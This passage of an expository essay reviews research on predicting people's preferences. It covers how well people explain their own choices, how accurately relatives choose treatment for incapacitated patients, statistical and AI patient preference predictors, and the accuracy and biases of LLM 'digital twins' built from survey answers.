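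Their objection does not apply to the posters, since the women rated their liking for the poster itself both times. But it does suggest that an agent should prefer questions like whether someone will enjoy a concert to questions like whether a bigger flat will make them happier. People can probably answer the first, but are much less likely to know the second, because a few weeks after moving they will spend most of the day thinking about something else.

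### Explanations that sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot observe what caused their choices, and instead work out what would plausibly have caused them. The reasons users give an agent may therefore be wrong. This matters because a reason seems more useful to an agent than a choice alone. Knowing only which shoes someone picked doesn't help the agent much in buying them a coat, but the reason they picked the shoes might apply to the coat too.

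In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

This does not quite prove that the shoppers were wrong about their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. They also suggest that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing, which would favour the last pair they saw. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who doubt much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions, have built on this point. If people compared the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one whenever it seemed no worse, position affected only the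 order of the comparisons, and they could truthfully deny choosing a pair for its position. Still, an interviewer who recorded a shopper's praise for the fabric would have learned nothing about why they chose that pair over the others.

Another experiment in the same article tested explanations more directly. Women read a long file about a job applicant and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They calculated how much each fact had affected the judgments from the differences between versions, and compared these effects with the participants' own accounts. They also asked people who had not read the file to guess how such facts would affect them.

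| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of participants' accounts with actual effects | Correlation of participants' accounts with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants explained their judgments of intelligence well, probably because everyone knows that grades are supposed to matter when judging intelligence. They could not explain why they liked the woman described in the file. In every case, their accounts closely resembled the guesses of people who had never seen the file. But each correlation rests on only five facts and on averages across people, so some individuals may have understood their own reasons quite well.

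To show that a particular person's explanation is wrong, researchers need to know something about the choice that the person does not. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) arranged this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the 15 trials, he secretly handed over the rejected one instead.

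Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they reported only afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned details that only the wrong photograph showed, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

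Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but none had turned into a programme of experiments. The experimenters swapped the photographs only after participants had chosen, so the method does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

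Participants might have noticed the swaps and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but the interviews relied on people's accounts of their own minds, so they are not decisive. Little was at stake in choosing between strangers' faces, but Hall (2010) reports similar results for the taste and smell of consumer goods. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. People would probably be harder to fool about a house or a favourite coat.

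### What to ask someone who is buying a sofa

Practical requirements are a good place to start because people can report them and the agent can use them without knowing anything about the person's taste. For example, a sofa may have to fit through a 75-centimetre door, or the cat may scratch leather. Nisbett and Wilson's argument allows such reasons to be accurate, because they expect people to explain themselves correctly when the real cause is obvious. Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that there are few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and that these are probably the true ones.

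To learn someone's taste in sofas, an agent can show them several and ask how much they like each, without asking why. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who analysed their reasons changed their attitudes, while people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not. Asking for reasons may also do less harm when the person knows the subject. In the poster experiment, giving reasons reduced later satisfaction mainly among women who had taken few art courses, although the comparison with more experienced women was too small to be conclusive. An interior designer's reasons for liking a sofa might therefore be more useful than those of a first-time buyer.

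Questions about future use need more caution. People tend to answer "Will you have guests to stay?" optimistically, whereas "How many times did guests stay last year?" is about something that has already happened. Other people may also be able to help. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents predicted how long students' romances would last better than the students did. But he also draws on work by Simine Vazire and others to argue that people know more than their acquaintances about their private feelings, such as doubt and anxiety. A partner may better predict whether anyone will use the sofa bed, but only the buyer may know that they dread having guests.

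If the agent does ask for reasons, it should record the person's ratings first, so that the explanation cannot influence them. The reason may still mislead the agent later. Suppose a woman picks a yellow sofa and says she likes cheerful colours. Her choice is evidence about only one sofa, but her explanation could lead the agent to buy yellow curtains and an orange rug too. Those would be bad purchases if she actually liked the sofa for its shape. Her confidence would not help the agent spot the mistake, since people in the face experiment sounded just as certain about choices they had not made. Asking her to confirm the agent's notes might not help either, because she could sincerely defend a preference that the agent had recorded wrongly.

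Developers could test whether people's explanations help an agent by giving it the same interviews with and without the explanations, then comparing how satisfied people are with each version's choices a month later. A test on the day of the interview could favour the version with explanations simply because people's ratings would still agree with what they had just said, as would have happened with the posters.

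## Relatives who choose treatment for a patient

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide about treatment, doctors usually turn to a relative. Most US states set an order in which to ask family members if the patient has not named anyone. The person who decides, called the surrogate, should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Many surrogates have had decades to get to know the patient, far more time than an agent gets in an interview. Their accuracy therefore gives some idea of how much knowing a person well helps in predicting what they want.

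### How often relatives guess right

An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly, so researchers use hypothetical cases with patients who can still answer. In one case, patients imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. Each patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and a relative separately guesses the patient's answer. The researchers then count how often the two match.

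*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by the patients were no more accurate than those who were simply next of kin.

Guessing at random whether a patient would accept or refuse treatment is right half the time, but a simple rule based on public opinion does much better. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers tested a rule that ignored everything about the individual. Surveys had found that most Americans would not want life-saving treatment if it left them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate, and that many would want it for even a 1% chance of an acceptable recovery. The rule therefore predicted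 that patients would accept treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of keeping those abilities, and refuse it otherwise. When a scenario gave no percentages, the rule predicted acceptance if the description was hopeful and refusal if it was bleak.

In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. The researchers suspect that the relatives did better here than in the full review because many of these scenarios were easier. If so, the choice of scenarios alone can change measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

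The rule makes the same prediction for every patient in a scenario, so always guessing the most common answer to each scenario would have scored at least as well. The relatives were no more accurate than that baseline, even though they had known the patients for years.

The relatives may still have known something useful. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients would refuse to be revived from a coma and 25 would accept. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, so it is wrong about all 25 who want treatment. Relatives could also be right about 75 patients, by recognising 60 of those who would refuse and 15 of those who would accept. They would then predict acceptance for 30 patients, and half of those 30 would want treatment, compared with a quarter of patients overall. The relatives and the rule would each make 25 mistakes, but a doctor who heard from the relatives would have good reason to hesitate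 before assuming that those 30 would refuse.

### Wanting it for yourself and wanting it for them

A relative who is unsure may fall back on what they would want in the patient's place. Marks and Arkes (2008), who studied seriously ill patients and their surrogates, call this projection. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would decide. They usually expected their partner to choose as they would. This is often a sensible guess because couples tend to have much in common, and it leads to mistakes only where they differ.

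However, the participants did not always follow these predictions when making choices. They were more likely to accept a life-saving treatment that could reduce quality of life when they were deciding for their partner. A study that scores only predictions would miss this tendency to favour keeping the other person alive.

*Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study of surrogates for people with dementia. The surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia also seemed to contribute to whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

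### Writing it down and talking it over

One remedy is for patients to tell their relatives what they want. Many do so in an advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would accept if they could no longer decide. In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether this helps. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate of their choice, usually a spouse or child. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in nine illnesses.

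The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In one group, surrogates made their predictions without help. In the other four, they first read a directive that the patient had filled in, which covered either specific medical scenarios or the patient's general values. In two of those four groups, surrogates also discussed the directive with the patient.

None of this significantly improved the predictions for any illness or treatment, even though these surrogates had just read the patient's wishes and some had discussed them. Each group had only about 80 pairs, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. The discussions did make surrogates seem to understand the patient better and feel more comfortable, at least in pairs where the patient had no earlier directive. Users could likewise say that an agent understands them after an interview, even if it has not become more accurate.

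Relatives who have discussed treatment with the patient often agree with them more, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. But that finding comes mainly from comparisons between families who had talked and families who had not, and families who talk about dying may understand each other better anyway. In an earlier randomised trial that the article describes, 30 older women discussed their values with their surrogates and 30 did not. The two groups showed no significant difference in agreement on 27 of 30 decisions. Conversation does appear to change how often surrogates admit that they don't know, according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025).

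The directive itself may be a poor record of what the patient wants. In *Default options in advance directives influence how patients set goals for end-of-life care*, researchers gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three forms. The share choosing comfort-oriented care was 77% when that option was already ticked, 61% when nothing was ticked, and 43% when life-extending care was ticked. The pre-ticked box changed many patients' answers even about end-of-life care, much as the wording of a question does when the stakes are lower.

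### Patients whose wishes change

A surrogate can also be wrong because the patient's wishes have changed since the two last spoke. Two reviews seem to disagree about how common this is. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Decisions to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than decisions to accept one. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of them at least half of the patients changed their minds.

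Part of the disagreement comes from how the newer review counted unstable wishes. Murali and colleagues treated a patient's wishes as unstable if they changed even once during a study, and the studies asked patients between two and seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients whose wishes changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

Random slips alone could produce such a pattern. Imagine patients whose real preference never changes but who give the other answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that *n* answers are not all the same is

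1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ

With two interviews, 18% of these patients would appear to change their minds, and with seven, 52% would, which is also a rise of about 7 points per interview. Counting everyone who ever changed an answer therefore does not separate slips from real changes of mind. The 10% is arbitrary, though, so this does not show that the changes in the real studies were slips.

Some of the changes clearly had a cause, such as a hospital stay. Researchers interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year, and 88 of them who had spent more than two days in hospital gave an extra interview about two weeks after going home. These 88 wanted life-sustaining treatment less than they had before their stay, but several months later their wishes had almost returned to what they were before. Yearly interviews alone would have made their wishes look stable, although a doctor who asked soon after the stay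 would have heard different answers.

Murali and colleagues also found three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes. These patients may have wanted the same things throughout and only learned later which treatment would provide them. Recording broad aims is not always safer, because these can change too. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, followed frail older people and found that the importance they gave to extending life was stable for only 61% of them, compared with 80% or more for other aims.

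These figures make the relatives' 68% look a little better, since patients do not always match their own earlier answers either. But the accuracy and stability figures come from different patients and different questions, so they cannot show what share of the possible improvement over a simple guess the relatives achieved.

### Predicting from people like the patient

The rule that was as accurate as the relatives treated all Americans alike. Its inventors expected a version that took account of age, religion and other characteristics to do better than relatives. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a version, called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in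 various scenarios. A statistical model would then use a patient's characteristics to estimate how likely the patient was to want a given treatment.

More than ten years later, Georg Starke's team built the first machine-learning version, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether people over 50 would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. *Can AI Surrogates Help Make Life-or-Death Medical Decisions?* (2025) reports that the models were up to 70% accurate and calls this better than many human surrogates.

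A score two points above the relatives' 68% in the older review would mean little, because the questions were different. The team also compared the models with the Swiss participants' own relatives, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, and that comparison is more useful. The models also need to be more accurate than simply guessing the most common answer for everyone.

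The test involved real people, but they were answering a survey about an imagined cardiac arrest, so it does not establish that the models can predict what patients in intensive care would want. At Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, a researcher named Ahmad has been preparing to test models on patient data, including injuries, medical history and earlier treatment choices. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reports that Ahmad had spent most of the year "in the conceptual phase" and hoped eventually to predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do.

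Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to say whether it was right. Those patients are probably less badly injured than the rest, and someone who is glad to be alive may say they would have wanted the treatment. The problem is worse for patients with no family, who might seem to need such a model most. If nobody can speak for them and there is no record of their wishes, doctors may never find out whether the model was wrong.

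In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version closer to the agents that shop and bargain for people. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, so that its predictions reflected that person's values. Earp and colleagues argue that this is technically feasible, but they did not build or test such a model. Park and colleagues found that interviews helped language models predict people's survey answers, but few people write about treatments such as feeding tubes in their messages. The model would usually have to infer a specific treatment choice from broader values, which the surrogates in Ditto's trial failed to do after reading about patients' values. A model might do better because it has no wishes of its own to project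 onto the patient, though it could instead default to what most people want.

### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Critics of the statistical predictor argue that it would not respect a patient's autonomy even if it were more accurate than a relative. Suppose that 90% of people with a patient's age, education and religion refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia, and the doctors withhold them for that reason. The patient may well have agreed, but the doctors acted on what other people want rather than on anything the patient valued or decided. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) sets out this objection and also criticises the personalised version of the predictor.

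*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that substituted judgment combines a factual claim about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that doctors should act on that decision. Better data can help only with the factual claim. Earp and colleagues hope that a model trained on the patient's own words would at least base its predictions on the right kind of evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) describes anchoring the decision in the patient's earlier values as a way of respecting the autonomy they once had. But the patient would not have made the decision themselves, even if the prediction were perfect.

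If the objection rules out predictors because the patient did not make the decision, it also counts against asking a daughter to predict what her mother would want. Defenders of relatives need some other reason for preferring them. One reason is that some families may find comfort in having a say, although others find it a terrible burden. Another is that some patients may care more about who decides than about what they decide.

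As a compromise, doctors could tell the family what the model predicts and follow the prediction unless the family objects. Relatives who are unsure might welcome this, but they might also defer to the prediction too readily, given how much a ticked box affected patients who were choosing for themselves.

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues suggested a more direct answer. While still able to decide, people could state in their advance directive whether they want a named relative or a predictor to choose their treatment. A patient who chose the predictor would have decided to rely on its prediction, though the prediction would still not be their own decision about treatment. Someone who would rather have their daughter choose, knowing that she may guess wrong, could write that instead.

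## Digital twins built from 500 survey answers

A questionnaire is cheaper than a long interview and asks everyone the same things, but it gives people little chance to say what matters most to them. This may matter little for predicting attitudes, since Park and colleagues found that survey answers worked about as well as interviews. Researchers mostly at Columbia University have tested survey-based digital twins on a much wider range of topics, from online privacy to luxury goods. They also published their data, so another team could check how much of the twins' accuracy came from information about the individual.

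### The same people in 19 new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced the data, called Twin-2K-500, in *Database Report*. In early 2025, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions in three online sessions. The questions covered their background (14 questions), personality (279), reasoning and knowledge (85), and attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing money (34). Another 48 came from classic experiments on judgment, and 40 were about whether people would buy a product at a given price. People answered these last 88 questions again in a fourth session.

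Toubia and colleagues held back 88 of each person's 500 survey answers and built the twin by putting the other 412, with their questions, into a language model's prompt. They then asked the twin the 88 held-back questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people answering the same questions again and 59.2% for random guesses. The twins' accuracy was therefore 88% of people's retest accuracy.

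Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. Before collecting data, they registered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. They gave each twin its person's answers to the original 500 questions, then asked it the same new questions as that person. For comparison, they also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, and separately with no personal information.

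| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Giving the model all 500 answers made it only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than giving it no information. The 0.2-point difference between the full record and the demographic facts could be due to chance. People's retest accuracy of 82% is only a rough guide to how accurate the model could have been, because it comes from the older questions and nobody answered the new ones twice.

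The record made more difference to correlation, which in this study compares people on one question at a time. If answers follow a bell curve, the twins' correlation of 0.197 means they would put two randomly chosen people in the right order 56% of the time. With the demographic facts, the figure would be 55%, and with a coin toss it would be 50%. The model without personal information had a correlation slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

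On a few questions, the twins did much better than this. For ratings of how little control people felt they had, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. The twins became much better at distinguishing people who felt less in control from those who felt more, but their predictions were hardly any closer to people's answers.

Changing the set-up made little difference. The best version used the same model (GPT-4.1) with the randomness in its answers set to the minimum, and reached a correlation of 0.232. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not produce a higher correlation. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

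### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five patterns in the twins' mistakes. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the answer of a model with no personal information, but 25.2% away from the answer of the person it was supposed to represent.

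Another is stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study's publication in *Science Advances*, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than a particular one. On average, the twins' answers were only 13.2% of the scale away from those of the model given demographic facts, about half as far as they were from the real people's answers. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because the two sets of model answers might be closer to each other even if the twins made good use of the record. Both come from the same model and share its tendencies, and people's answers contain slips and changes of mood that no twin could predict.

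More direct evidence of stereotyping comes from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models only demographic profiles, including party and ideology, and asked them questions from US political surveys. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. The most extreme result came from GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than those in the Columbia study, so better models do not necessarily stereotype less.

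More detailed information can help, though. Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests with Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched that person's 61% of the time and those of a model without personal information 75% of the time. When it had an interview and survey answers, the figures were 73% and 64%.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a pattern Peng and colleagues call representation bias. The models may have seen more text by such people in training. Another possible reason is that moderates give answers nearer the middle of the scale, so a middling guess is less wrong for them. Some groups may also be easier to predict because they answer more consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, the gaps in accuracy by education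 and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups answered when retested.

The fourth distortion is ideological bias. The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than their humans' answers were, and they described targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. In the earlier data from Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of people supported deporting more people who were in the United States illegally, but only 26% of the twins gave that answer. This bias is hard to correct by adding more twins, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

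The last is hyper-rationality, a tendency to be better informed and more logical than the person. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of people knew that the answer was 54, compared with 98.8% of twins, and an anchor that shifted people's guesses had no effect on the twins. They also described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins, so an agent that chose as the twins did would have accepted it for many people who did not want it.

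The twins do show some human biases. They reproduced the framing effect and some other famous results, possibly because the model's training data described them. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly preferred the default option in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. Accuracy on textbook examples therefore may not carry over to everyday choices, such as what someone buys in a shop.

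It may be hard to guess where the twins will go wrong. The researchers described five of the experiments to 68 people, mostly academics and managers, and asked them to predict the effects on humans and on twins. The group's average predictions were consistent with the true effect on humans in all five experiments, but with the effect on twins in only two.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

A correlation of 0.20 could have two very different causes. The twins may be missing lasting differences between people, or people's answers may be so changeable that nobody could predict them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two by splitting each answer into parts:

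answer = item mean + individual deviation

individual deviation = stable signal + noise

stable signal = general tendency + question-specific tendency

The individual deviation is how far one person's answer lies from the item mean. The stable signal is the part of that deviation that recurs when the person answers again. Some of the stable signal is a tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, whatever the question. The rest is specific to the question, such as an unusual dislike of opera.

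Suppose three people rate how much they enjoy three things from 0 to 100, and do so again a month later:

| | Hiking | Opera | Spicy food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 85, then 75 | 30, then 30 | 65, then 75 |
| Eli | 35, then 45 | 55, then 45 | 60, then 60 |
| Farah | 60, then 60 | 35, then 45 | 25, then 15 |
| Item mean, both times | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Dana first gave hiking 85, which is 25 above the item mean. Her two ratings of hiking average 80, so 20 of those 25 points are stable and 5 are noise. (The numbers are chosen so that the noise in the two ratings cancels out.) Her stable deviations for hiking, opera and spicy food are +20, −10 and +20, which average +10. That is her general tendency, and what remains is specific to each question:

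| Dana's first answers | Hiking | Opera | Spicy food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| General tendency | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Question-specific tendency | +10 | −20 | +10 |
| Noise | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Answer | 85 | 30 | 65 |

An agent that guessed the item means would be 25, 10 and 15 points off. If it were also told that Dana is enthusiastic by nature, it would guess 70, 50 and 60. Those guesses would be closer for hiking and spicy food but further off for opera, so it might buy her an opera ticket by mistake. To avoid that, it would need information about Dana's taste in opera specifically.

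One can measure how much each part matters by squaring the deviations and adding them up. For the nine first answers in the example, the total is 2,550, of which 1,800 comes from question-specific tendencies, 600 from general tendencies and 150 from noise. Question-specific tendencies therefore account for 71% of the variance, a measure of variation based on these squares.

Real answers don't cancel out as neatly, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the shares with a statistical model. They used 49 of the Twin-2K-500 questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. All 49 had ordered answers on a fixed scale. Of the variance in individual deviations, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. Question-specific tendencies accounted for 54.8 percentage points of the stable part, and general tendencies for only 6.4.

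Most of the variation between people's answers is therefore stable enough to predict, at least over a month. But little of it comes from broad traits that show up in every answer, so a good description of someone's character may not help an agent much in predicting their view of a particular thing.

### How much the twins recovered

The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific signal and about a third of the much smaller general tendency. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never saw, recovered 58% and 88% respectively, falling short of 100% because those answers contained noise too.

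Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted combination of the person's other answers, while keeping the weights small. It used the same records as the twins but was also trained on other participants' answers to each target question. The next table shows how much of the variance in individual deviations each method explained. Nobody answered the new studies twice, so there are no figures there for predictions from people's earlier answers.

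| Method | Repeated Twin-2K-500 questions | New studies |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Ridge regression | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Person's own earlier answer | 37% | – |
| Perfect knowledge of stable views | 61% | – |

(The 37% is the square of the retest correlation between deviations, 0.612.)

The twins' score of 4.4% is small, but it reflects real information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues 10,000 times paired each person with predictions made for someone else in the same study, and the score never exceeded 0.04%.

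But even with this information, the twins were less accurate than the item mean, which is everyone else's average answer to a question. In the new studies, the item mean was 76.9% accurate on the 133 questions that Ahn and colleagues used, compared with 75.8% for the best twins. On the repeated questions, the item mean reached 92.6% of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0%. The 88% that Toubia and colleagues reported is therefore lower than an agent could score by predicting the same answer for everyone. Ahn and colleagues found that the item mean also beat the models in two other datasets, and they call models like these item-mean surrogates.

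It may seem odd that a twin with some knowledge of a person could do worse than a guess that ignores the person. The reason is that its guesses can vary too much for the little it knows. Let *r* be the correlation between guesses and answers on one question, and let *s* be the spread of the guesses divided by the spread of people's answers. If the guesses have the right average, then

squared error of the guesses / squared error of the item mean = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

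For the best twins, *r* was about 0.23 and *s* was typically 0.63, which gives 1.11, or 11% more error than the item mean. The same twins would do best with a spread of 0.23, but even then they would have only 5% less error than the item mean. (The studies score absolute errors, not squared ones, but the same problem can arise.) The twins' answers varied too little to resemble a real population's but too much to be the best guesses about individuals. A market researcher who wants a realistic crowd would have to increase the spread, while a shopper who wants a good guess would have to reduce it.

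The comparison with the item mean is also somewhat unfair, because the twins can answer a new question without a survey of other people. They also had to estimate the average, and in the new studies their averages were off by 8.6 points out of 100. But removing these errors raised the share of the variance in deviations that the twins explained only from 4.4% to 5.7%, so the errors were not the main reason the twins failed to tell people apart.

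Peng and colleagues estimated how large a survey the twins could replace. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on the same records and on some participants' answers to each target question. It needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and from about 75 to match their accuracy. A company that wants to know which customers might like a new product could therefore use twins instead of a small survey. Being able to do without a survey may matter more for an agent acting for one person, since it will often face choices for which it has no survey, though it still cannot count on the twin's answer being right for that person.

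### Records that resemble the question

Richer records improve the predictions. In the new studies, the twins explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no personal information, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with the full record. But the benefit depends heavily on what the record contains. A personality test may show that Dana is open to new experiences, but it probably won't show that she dislikes opera.

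The repeated questions provide some evidence for this. Ten of them asked people how strongly they supported various policies. The twins recovered question-specific signal amounting to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on these ten, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions from other tasks. People's question-specific views were about equally stable in both sets, so there was plenty to predict in each. The obvious explanation is that the record included party and ideology, which help a good deal in predicting someone's view of a policy but little in predicting how they will judge a doctor's decision or a gamble.

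Peng and colleagues found that twins' correlations were *lower* on political outcomes in the new studies, which seems to contradict this, but the comparisons are different. Ahn and colleagues compared support for policies with a small set of mostly non-political tasks, while Peng and colleagues compared politics with topics such as personality and social behaviour, on which the record contained hundreds of answers. Peng and colleagues also included political outcomes other than support for policies, such as opinions of people who donate to both parties, and knowing someone's party may be much less useful for predicting those.

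Kinzinger and Hartmann offer the strongest evidence that long records help. In their German data, the best correlation was 0.59, which would put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. More information helped most on the questions the model answered badly without personal information. Going from basic demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third. One of their three models also varied its answers about as much as people do, so simulated answers don't have to vary less than real ones.

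They suggest that the German survey contains more information that distinguishes individuals than Twin-2K-500 does. That is plausible, but they also drew their test questions at random from the same pool as the questions in the record. Although they had removed near-duplicates, the record could still contain questions closely related to a test question. Someone's answers about their job, for example, might nearly determine their answer about income. The survey also included many migrants and refugees, and about a fifth of the test questions concerned migration and integration, on which people's circumstances differ widely. The Columbia team's new studies were designed for other purposes, so their questions were not so closely connected to the record.

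The regressions suggest that part of the problem is that the models fail to use what the records contain. On the repeated questions, ridge regression explained almost three times as much of the variance in deviations as the twins did with the same records, partly because it could learn from other people how answers are related. But in the new studies even ridge regression explained only 9%, and XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 after training on 650 people. A better method might find more, but most of what made people's answers to the new questions distinctive was probably not in their records.

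A few reactions to other sofas may therefore help an agent choose a sofa more than 279 answers about personality would. The user's own earlier answer was the best predictor in these data, but that isn't a reason for the agent to ask about everything, because once it has asked about the exact purchase, it has less need to predict the answer.

### Why fine-tuning helped in one study and hurt in others

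Researchers disagree about whether training the model further would solve the problem. Fine-tuning improved predictions for Park and colleagues' participants but made them worse in both sets of Columbia data:

| Study | What the model was trained on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Other people's answers to the test questions | Exact matches | 69.0% | 75.2% |
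| Peng and colleagues | Answers to the older Twin-2K-500 questions | Question-specific signal recovered | 4.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Toubia and colleagues | Records of 500 people, with some answers to the test questions | Question-specific signal recovered | 5.7 points | 0.5 points |

(Ahn and colleagues calculated the figures for the two Columbia models, in percentage points of the variance in individual deviations.)

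The most obvious difference is in the training data. Park and colleagues trained their model on other people's answers to the target questions, so it could learn, for example, how people who talk about church in a certain way tend to answer a question about abortion. Peng and colleagues tuned their model on the same panel's answers to different questions, so it had to apply what it learned to new topics.

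Results from another fine-tuned model suggest that this is difficult. Ahn and colleagues tested a version of Socrates, a model that its developers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on those experiments, but only 0.7% on 40 others outside its training data. A general-purpose model without this training explained 1.5% to 1.8% on both sets. The 7.6% may partly reflect memorised answers, but either way the benefit did not extend to new experiments.

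Training data cannot fully explain the poor results of fine-tuning, because Toubia and colleagues tuned their model on some of the answers to the test questions and its predictions still got worse. They had fewer people to train on and describe only light tuning, with few details, so it is hard to know what went wrong. Peng and colleagues' tuned model also became worse at following instructions, and the gap between its average answers and people's grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. Such a large error suggests that the training damaged the model. These two cases are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning must fail.

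The measures differ too. A model can match more answers exactly just by learning which answer is most common. Park and colleagues also had models predict how participants would behave in economic games, in which people divided real money. The fine-tuned model had a lower average error than any of the untuned ones, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

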